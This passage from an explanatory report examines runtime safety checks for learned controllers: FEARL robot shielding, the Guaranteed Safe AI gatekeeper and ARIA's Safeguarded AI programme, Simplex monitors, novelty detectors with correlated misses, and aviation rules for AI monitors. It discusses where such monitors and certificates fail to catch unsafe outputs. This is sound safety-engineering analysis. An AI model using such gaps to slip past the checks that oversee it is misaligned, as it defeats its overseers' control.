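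Zheng and colleagues therefore advise against trying to verify the foundation model. They propose defining exactly what passes between the model and the rest of the system, and proving properties of the parts that receive it. V is then a set of values at this interface.

### A small module between the model and the motors

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, built such an interface for robots and called the design FEARL. It consists of two networks:

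1. The controller, which contains the foundation model, condenses the image and the instruction into a message z of 12 to 128 numbers. Its last step forces each number to lie between −1 and 1.
2. The safety module reads z together with simple sensor readings s, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the action. It has two layers of 32 units.

The property to be proved has this form:

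for every s in a region R and every possible message z, the safety module does not choose an action that is forbidden in R.

The property covers every message, so it holds even if the foundation model misreads the image or follows a malicious instruction. The limits of −1 and 1 are needed because the verifier can only search a bounded set. In one test, the foundation model has about 256 million parameters and the safety module has about 2,000.

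Each rule forbids a single action under a given condition. Indoors, a wheeled robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward, and its scanner measures 11 distances across the half-circle in front of it. One rule forbids driving forward when the three middle distances are at most 0.2 m. Outdoors, a four-legged robot that is within 2 m of the edge of its area must not walk any closer to that edge. At run time, FEARL uses verification-guided shielding, so the shield replaces forbidden actions only outside the certified region.

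| Simulated task | Moving on a plane | Indoor, purpose-built controller | Indoor, SmolVLA (a ready-made robot model) | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified share of the safety module's inputs | 99.4% | 78.9% | 91.2% | 82.7% |
| Verification time | 23 s | 25 min | 45 min | 55 min |
| Violations, no shield | 0% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Violations, with shield | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps in which the shield replaced the action | 0.09% | 0.12% | 1.13% | 0.74% |
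| Success, no shield | 100% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 89.6% |
| Success, with shield | 100% | 71.3% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

SmolVLA's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although Corsi and colleagues describe the losses in performance as small. The shield replaced only 1.13% of SmolVLA's actions, or about six in a full 500-step run. Presumably a few forced turns near an obstacle are enough to keep the robot from reaching its target. The certified share did not predict this loss, since the controller with the lower share (78.9%) lost less than two points.

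### How much the certificate guarantees

The verifier works by sampling, and FEARL omits the exact second check that the earlier shielding work used in Particle World. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume violates a rule. The shield does not act there, so the paper limits the rate of violations with this formula:

violation rate ≤ 0.005 × (certified share) × (highest visiting density).

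The density is 1 everywhere if the robot encounters all inputs equally often. If one distance reading always stays in the same half of its range, the highest density is at least 2. If ten of the 11 readings do, it is at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At a density of 1,000, the limit for the 78.9% case is 0.005 × 0.789 × 1,000 ≈ 3.9. A rate cannot exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing for this case once the density is above about 250.

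A similar formula limits the loss in performance, and Corsi and colleagues use it to explain why the losses are small. It cannot do so for SmolVLA, because even at the lowest possible density of 1, it allows a loss of 500 × 0.088 = 44 times the highest return a run can earn.

The certified shares are also hard to interpret. In the outdoor task, the rules forbid an action in only a quarter of all combinations of position and heading. Any network complies in the other three quarters, so most of the certified 82.7% does not depend on what the network learned. The indoor rules, as written, apply to only about 1% of possible scans. Any network would comply on the other 99%, yet the verifier certified only 78.9%. Either the 78.9% refers to a smaller set of inputs, or the verifier left many regions undecided where no rule applies.

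A program could test every proposed action, as with the braking car's rule, using 13 comparisons indoors. This would remove the 0.5% gap and the need to store a certified region. Verification is still useful before deployment because it shows where the network depends on the shield.

The rules do not define a recoverable set either. If obstacles are within 0.2 m on both sides, the indoor rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, so the shield has no permitted action.

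Corsi and colleagues also ran the indoor system on a real robot. The robot never collided in 18 runs with the shield, but it collided in 27.8% of runs without it. It reached its target in 61.1% of runs both with and without the shield. If both groups had 18 runs, a difference in collisions this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, so the shield probably helped. But the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as about 15%, since a robot with that rate would complete 18 runs without a collision about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05).

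The certificate for the real robot is weaker than those for the simulations. It covers 77.1% of the inputs with 97.6% confidence, and the verifier sampled 100 points per region instead of 3,500. At that confidence, 100 points without a violation show only that violations make up less than about 4% of a region. The stated limit of 0.5% can at best hold for the regions combined.

The shield also depends on assumptions about the scanner. If a ray returns no reading, the program enters 3 m, the value for free space, so a pane of glass that reflects no light back would be recorded as free space. The program also averages the last three to five scans, which delays the readings by 0.1 to 0.2 s. At the simulated top speed of 0.25 m/s, the robot covers up to 5 cm in that time, a quarter of the 0.2 m threshold. But having separate sensors helped in one run when the position tracker failed. The robot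 lost its way but still avoided obstacles, because the shield uses only the scanner.

### A gatekeeper for general-purpose AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) aim to extend formal guarantees to AI systems of any kind. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the AI's inputs and outputs, not the effects of those outputs.

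The guarantee applies when the world model is accurate, so the proposal includes a monitor that checks for signs of inaccuracy. If the monitor detects any, it disables the AI, and a trustworthy backup brings the system to a safe state. For a self-driving car, the monitor would check whether the car is still in its operating domain. The backup would satisfy a smaller specification that relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

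Operators could also approve the AI for a limited time, after which it has to pass verification again or stop. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation that shows why this helps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and ten steps a second, this is 96.5% for an hour but 42% for a day. Hourly approvals keep each guarantee strong, but the risk still adds up over the day unless the monitor or the new verification catches the errors.

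*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) turned these ideas into a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme centred on a planned "gatekeeper", built with the help of foundation models, that would let an AI act only within a verified specification. Teams of people would audit the world model, because every proof depends on it. The programme aimed to demonstrate such a system in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

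ARIA has since changed course:

- In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained why the agency had cancelled the machine-learning part. Dalrymple, then the director, expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon without special funding.
- ARIA later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and gave priority to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives the speed of AI progress as the reason. Projects from the first round continue, including one that has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains.
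- In May 2026, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan by the new director, called international agreement on a gatekeeper "less likely". The plan moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification.

The revised plan keeps the runtime check as an additional layer of defence. It also mentions a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as a possible design for later work on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme ends in late 2027, and its funding page announces only a few further projects.

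None of these decisions followed from a failed test of the gatekeeper. But in an earlier call for proposals, archived in *Funded projects*, ARIA said that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". ARIA had planned to use the cancelled round to show this for physical systems.

### Objections to the specification and the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications are hard to write. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. They could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of its neural network. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary conditions but fail once an AI optimises for it.

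The world model has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could hardly get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker says one proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker welcomes formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety work, and expects that developers who built it instead of general AI could not compete.

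These objections are strong against a specification such as "no human comes to harm" but much weaker against narrow ones. For example, the proof for the braking car needs limits on acceleration and braking but does not need to model chemistry.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, accurate world models must be possible. This last reply shows at most that a good predictive model can exist, not that people could audit it or that a verifier could use it.

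They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They propose letting the model allow a set of behaviours for each person and verifying the AI against all of them. This is sound if the set is large enough, but a car that had to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians did could hardly move in a city. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes, as a vision for future research, that agents learn a predictive model together with a verifiable abstraction of it and correct both during operation.

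### Which properties have a usable interface

A runtime check needs a few numbers or symbols that determine whether the property holds, and a trustworthy source for them.

| Property | What the check has to read | Usable interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from obstacles and boundaries | Distances and position | Yes, if reliable sensors measure them |
| Keep speed or temperature within limits | The measured state and the proposed action | Yes |
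| Make no DNA sequence on a fixed list | The sequence | Yes, though a slightly altered sequence may pass |
| Put no glass near the edge of a table | The type and position of each object | Only with learned perception, which nobody can fully verify |
| Make no DNA sequence that could harm people | The effects of the molecule on the body | None known |
| Give no harmful advice and tell no lies | The consequences of the advice, or the model's beliefs | None known |

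Corsi and colleagues give the glass as an example of the kind of rule they exclude from FEARL. The rule is easy to write once a program has the positions of the glass and the edge. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception network report its uncertainty, how long a result is valid and, where necessary, "unknown". They admit that the link between such symbols and the open world often remains incomplete.

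Runtime checks can be applied to software agents whose actions are already structured data. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) is a company's description of its own agent system for engineering and space operations. Learned models propose actions, and a rules engine checks each consequential one, with its physical units, against fixed limits. A validated program, such as a physics simulation, then makes the final decision. In 100 tests on new aircraft shapes, the share of simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%. This measures how useful the system is, not how many dangerous actions the rules would miss.

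The same division applies to office agents. A program can check a payment's amount and recipient against a list before the money leaves the account, but it has no comparable test for whether the agent's accompanying e-mail will mislead its reader.

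## Whether the check only moves the unverified assumption

Every check described so far depends on something that nobody has proved, such as a sensor's largest error, the similarity of future drives to past ones or the grip of the tyres on the next stretch of road. This invites the charge that a runtime check only moves the unverified assumption from the network to the detector. Spelled out, the argument runs:

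1. The certificate holds only for inputs in V.
2. The system is therefore safe only if every input lies in V or the check catches it.
3. Whether the check catches an input depends on a further assumption about sensors, data or dynamics.
4. Nobody has verified this further assumption.
5. So the system is no better assured than it was without the check.

### Testing the argument

The certificate holds only in V. Safety doesn't require the check to catch every input outside V, because the network handles some of them well, such as the reading at 35 m and 17 m/s. But nobody knows in advance which inputs those are, so a guarantee does require the check to catch every input outside V. A guarantee also requires a fallback that still works when the check rejects an input. Once the network has sped up at 51 m and 22 m/s, even a correct rejection comes too late for the fallback to work.

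Every check depends on some assumption about sensors, data or dynamics, but the system often needed that assumption anyway. For example, a car whose network brakes based on the gap ahead needs an accurate gap sensor and working brakes with or without a check. With a membership test and a verified fallback, the network no longer has to act well on every input, but the switching program has to work and hard braking must not cause accidents of its own. A novelty check adds the assumption that dangerous inputs look unfamiliar.

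Unverified assumptions differ greatly in how much evidence can support them. Engineers can measure on a test track whether the brakes deliver 5 m/s², and repeat the test in the rain. They can compare a distance sensor with a more accurate instrument. But no test before deployment can establish that future drives will be exchangeable with the calibration drives. A conformal martingale can detect during operation that they are not, but only after a delay. Nobody can prove a limit on a camera network's error over all possible images, and tests cover only images already collected.

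Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Two assumptions can both lack a proof while one is far more likely to hold than the other. Also, leaving aside accidents that involve the fallback, an accident outside V now requires the check to miss the input and the network to act badly on it, whereas before the network's failure alone was enough. That is an improvement unless the check misses exactly those inputs on which the network fails.

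### What each design still assumes

All four designs in the table need the monitor program and the switch to work on time. They differ in what else they need:

| Design | From the network | From the data | From the sensors | From the vehicle and the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-region lookup | The deployed network matches the one in the proof, and the property is the right one | Nothing | Errors stay within the margins of the stored regions | The fallback can still prevent an accident when the lookup rejects an input |
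| Novelty score | The network acts well on familiar inputs | Dangerous inputs get high scores; for the false-alarm limit, past and future inputs are exchangeable | Dangerous sensor errors make the input look unfamiliar | The fallback can still prevent an accident when the alarm comes |
| Simplex without a network certificate | Nothing | Nothing | Errors stay within the monitor's margins | The model of the motion is right for every possible action, and the fallback works from every recoverable state |
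| Lookup combined with Simplex (the network acts only if both tests accept) | Nothing, if the Simplex assumptions hold | Nothing | Errors stay within the margins of both tests | The fallback works from every recoverable state; the certificate can make up for some errors in the model |

Imagining that engineers replace the network is one way to test whether an assumption still concerns it. With Simplex, the safety argument stays the same. With a lookup, a proof program has to produce a new list, but this adds no unproved claim. With a novelty score, engineers have to find out again which familiar inputs the new network gets wrong, which was the open question before they added the check.

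The objection fails most clearly for the ACAS Xu safety net, which falls back on the original table. The safety net still depends on the table being right, as the older system did, and on the stored list and the lookup code being correct.

Simplex replaces a claim about a network with thousands of parameters with claims about a few physical quantities. These claims can also be false. Jäger and colleagues' model of a path-following robot left out wheel slip and motor delays, but a few runs on the real robot exposed the error, and the researchers could then correct for it. A rare fault in a network can go undetected through far more testing.

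The charge that the check only moves the unverified assumption is largely right for novelty scores. Many scores use the network's own features or confidence, so an input that misleads the network can also mislead the score. Grosvenor and colleagues make the same objection to a model's own confidence, which "shares every blind spot of the model it is judging". A separate detector avoids this dependence, but Fang and colleagues proved that no useful class of detectors is learnable without some restriction on what the novel inputs can be.

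The objection also holds when a camera network supplies the state that a lookup or a Simplex monitor tests. Either test can then be correct and still approve a dangerous state because the network has misjudged the gap. Al-Eryani's theorem on corrupted sensors shows that no processing can tell a safe state from an unsafe one when the readings fit both equally well. An independent source of measurements helps. *Perception Simplex* uses a laser-based detector with a formula for the height at which its algorithm is certain to find an obstacle. Engineers can test this formula with cardboard boxes, and it replaces the claim that a network recognises every obstacle.

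A sceptic can ask who checks the monitor, and who checks that check. These questions can stop once the remaining assumptions are ones engineers already accept for machines without learned components, such as working brakes and conventionally tested software.

### Does the certificate add anything to Simplex?

The sceptic has a better argument, which is that a certificate for the network adds no safety because the Simplex proof holds whatever the network does. If the proof's assumptions are true, the system is already safe and the certificate can only reduce the number of interventions. A certificate about the network's output also can't make those assumptions true if they are false because the road is icy or the gap sensor is wrong.

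For the braking car, the first half of this argument is correct, because the Simplex monitor already accepts every state in V. There are three replies of differing strength.

**Fewer interventions can mean fewer accidents.** Suppose the fallback makes a hard stop once in ten hours, and one stop in 100,000 causes a rear-end collision. That is one collision per million hours, and halving the stops would prevent half of these collisions. To get this benefit, engineers must let the network act when either test accepts. In the states that only the lookup accepts, safety depends on the certificate, so the risk from an error in the proof or the lookup code has to be smaller than the risk from the extra stops it avoids. Retraining the network can also reduce interventions, as Phan and colleagues showed.

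**A certificate can make up for some errors in the model.** Suppose the engine can accelerate the car at 4 m/s², but the engineers assumed 2 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car could cover 2.02 m in one period and reach 20.4 m/s, from which the fallback needs 41.62 m. The monitor should switch at 43.6 m but switches at 42.8 m, so a network that accelerates at the last moment can cause a collision. If the network may act only where a proof shows that it does not speed the car up, the engineers' mistake does no harm. This protection requires both tests to accept, which leads to more interventions. It doesn't cover ice or a faulty gap sensor, which invalidate the safety arguments for both the certificate and the monitor.

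**Some tasks have no recoverable set.** When a network answers "no pedestrian", a Simplex monitor has neither a formula for the right answer nor a more reliable answer to switch to. A proof about the network could help in principle, but current proofs mostly show stability rather than correctness. ACAS Xu is a better example of where proofs help, because its network is required to match a table, and without proofs the system would have to consult the full table in every state.

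The sceptic is therefore right about systems like the car, where a simple fallback and a good model of the motion exist. Engineers building such a system should work on the brakes, the sensors and the model before they try to verify the network. The certificate matters most where Simplex is unavailable or its model is doubtful.

### Failure rates and correlated misses

Whether a check improves assurance also depends on how much risk remains. Call any period in which the inputs lie outside V an excursion, and call it dangerous if the network would cause a failure when left in charge. If excursions occur λ times an hour, a share p of them is dangerous and the check misses a share m of the dangerous ones, then

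failures per hour = λ · p · m.

If inputs leave the verified regions once per 1,000 hours, each excursion has a 10% chance of causing a failure, and the check misses 5% of excursions, the failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.000005 per hour, or five per million hours. Without the check, there would be 100 failures per million hours, so the check prevents 95% of them.

This calculation assumes that the check misses dangerous and harmless excursions equally often. But a test usually measures misses over all excursions. Out of 1,000 excursions, 100 are dangerous and the check misses 50 in total. In the worst case, all 50 are dangerous:

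| | Dangerous excursions missed (of 100) | Harmless excursions missed (of 900) | Failures per hour | Multiple of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 900 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Misses spread evenly | 5 | 45 | 5 in a million | 5,000 |
| All misses are dangerous | 50 | 0 | 50 in a million | 50,000 |

The measured miss rate is 5% in both of the last two rows, but the failure rate differs by a factor of ten. In the worst case, the check prevents only half of the failures. Misses could plausibly be concentrated among dangerous excursions when the same cause misleads both the network and the check, for example if glare blinds a camera that both use. Engineers should therefore measure the miss rate on dangerous excursions alone.

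The last column uses aviation's customary limit for a catastrophic failure on a large aeroplane, one per billion flight hours. With these numbers, the check meets that limit only if it misses at most one dangerous excursion in 100,000. By the rule of three from the section on familiar inputs, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 dangerous excursions without a miss. They occur once in 10,000 hours, so observing that many would take three billion hours, as long as it would take to show directly that the whole system fails at most once per billion hours. Simulation can produce dangerous excursions much faster, but then the evidence depends on how closely the simulated ones resemble the real ones.

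Several monitors could reach the limit if their misses were independent. With a miss rate of 5% each, four monitors would all miss about six in a million dangerous excursions. But if 1% of dangerous excursions escape every monitor, there will be at least one failure per million hours, however many monitors engineers add. Grosvenor and colleagues report a similar concern about digital controls in nuclear plants, where identical copies of a program share its faults. The established defence there is to use different designs.

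An exact lookup misses an input only if the list, the code, the hardware or the reading is wrong, so it avoids the statistical problem. Its failure rate depends mainly on faults that engineers also have to control in systems without a neural network.

The formula leaves out accidents that the fallback causes. At ten frames a second, a detector with one false alarm per million frames raises about 0.036 false alarms an hour. The resulting accidents would stay below one per billion hours only if fewer than 1 in 36 million uses of the fallback caused an accident.

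### What aviation guidance asks of the monitor

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to build in monitors that test whether

- the inputs stay within the operational design domain, both in range and in distribution,
- the outputs stay within the specified performance limits,
- the confidence in the outputs stays at the specified level.

EASA's objectives also require developers to record the results, but they set no limit on the monitor's miss rate or detection delay. They describe the design domain as the domain "in which the AI/ML constituent performance is guaranteed", but elsewhere EASA asks for generalisation bounds, which limit the average error over a distribution rather than the error on each input. An input can therefore pass the monitor and still lie outside every verified region.

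Developers also have to decide where the domain ends. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for this because EASA gives no further guidance on how to define the domain. Torens and Gupta (2025), also from the Center, list possible limits such as an altitude range, lighting, weather and a permitted area, and give the example of a system that may operate only between 10 am and 2 pm. An altimeter or a clock can check limits like these without the network, so this part of the monitor is independent and easy to test. The check on the distribution is a novelty check, so it has the same weaknesses as other novelty checks.

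EASA's rules on recording address the assumption about data more directly. The concept paper gives the example of a developer using recorded flights to check whether the inputs have drifted from the original assumptions about the domain. The recordings can show that an assumption has failed, but only after at least one flight has been affected.

EASA also limits how critical a learned component can be. Aviation grades components by development assurance level, from A for those whose failure could be catastrophic down to E. EASA will initially accept learned components only if they contain nothing at level A or B, or nothing above level D if they learn without labels. Many density and reconstruction models learn without labels, so a novelty monitor built on one would face a stricter limit than the network it guards, which is trained on labelled data. In conventional systems, an independent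 backup can justify a lower level for a component. EASA doesn't allow such reductions for items inside the learned part, so apparently adding a monitor cannot make a network acceptable for the most critical functions until the agency revisits the limit.

ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance, follows the Simplex pattern. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes the 2017 edition as treating the network's output as untrusted even when the inputs are trustworthy. The monitor is conventional software with its own certification, and it switches to an assured fallback that may offer fewer functions. This design gives good assurance that the monitor's code works, but it leaves open whether the code tests the right condition.

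In He and Schumann's system, two networks estimate a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images, and a monitor chooses between them or switches to the fallback. To find where each network performs well, the researchers ran a flight simulator, at about three minutes a run, and fitted a statistical model that concentrates on cases near the safety limits. They then turned the results into formulas for the monitor. The monitor cannot compare the networks' estimates with the true position, because it receives only signals from the aircraft. He and Schumann call its judgement that the chosen network is safe "assured", but a certified program can correctly evaluate a wrong formula. The unverified assumption has therefore moved from the networks to the simulator and the statistical model. The switch to the fallback has a stronger basis, provided that the monitor recognises when to use it.

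SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard for learned components. According to their overview of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in operation. Developers must first assess the hazards of the function, and they cannot use the standard for aircraft components above level C. For ground-based air traffic systems, the draft allows one software level that EASA's concept paper excludes.

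The overview mainly covers the development process and does not mention runtime monitors. It treats a deployed model as either qualified or not qualified, whereas a region check lets engineers use a network only where they have verified it. Grosvenor and colleagues write that the joint standard and EASA's framework both place a learned component behind an independently designed monitor. But EASA's monitoring objectives never mention independence, and one of them relies on a confidence value for the component's own output.

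The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in its annual report that month. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) has proposed a third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, that adds reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of the controllers in the shielding experiments. The proposal also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. In those operations, developers could not rely on a safety pilot for the independent check, the way Hobbs and colleagues did.
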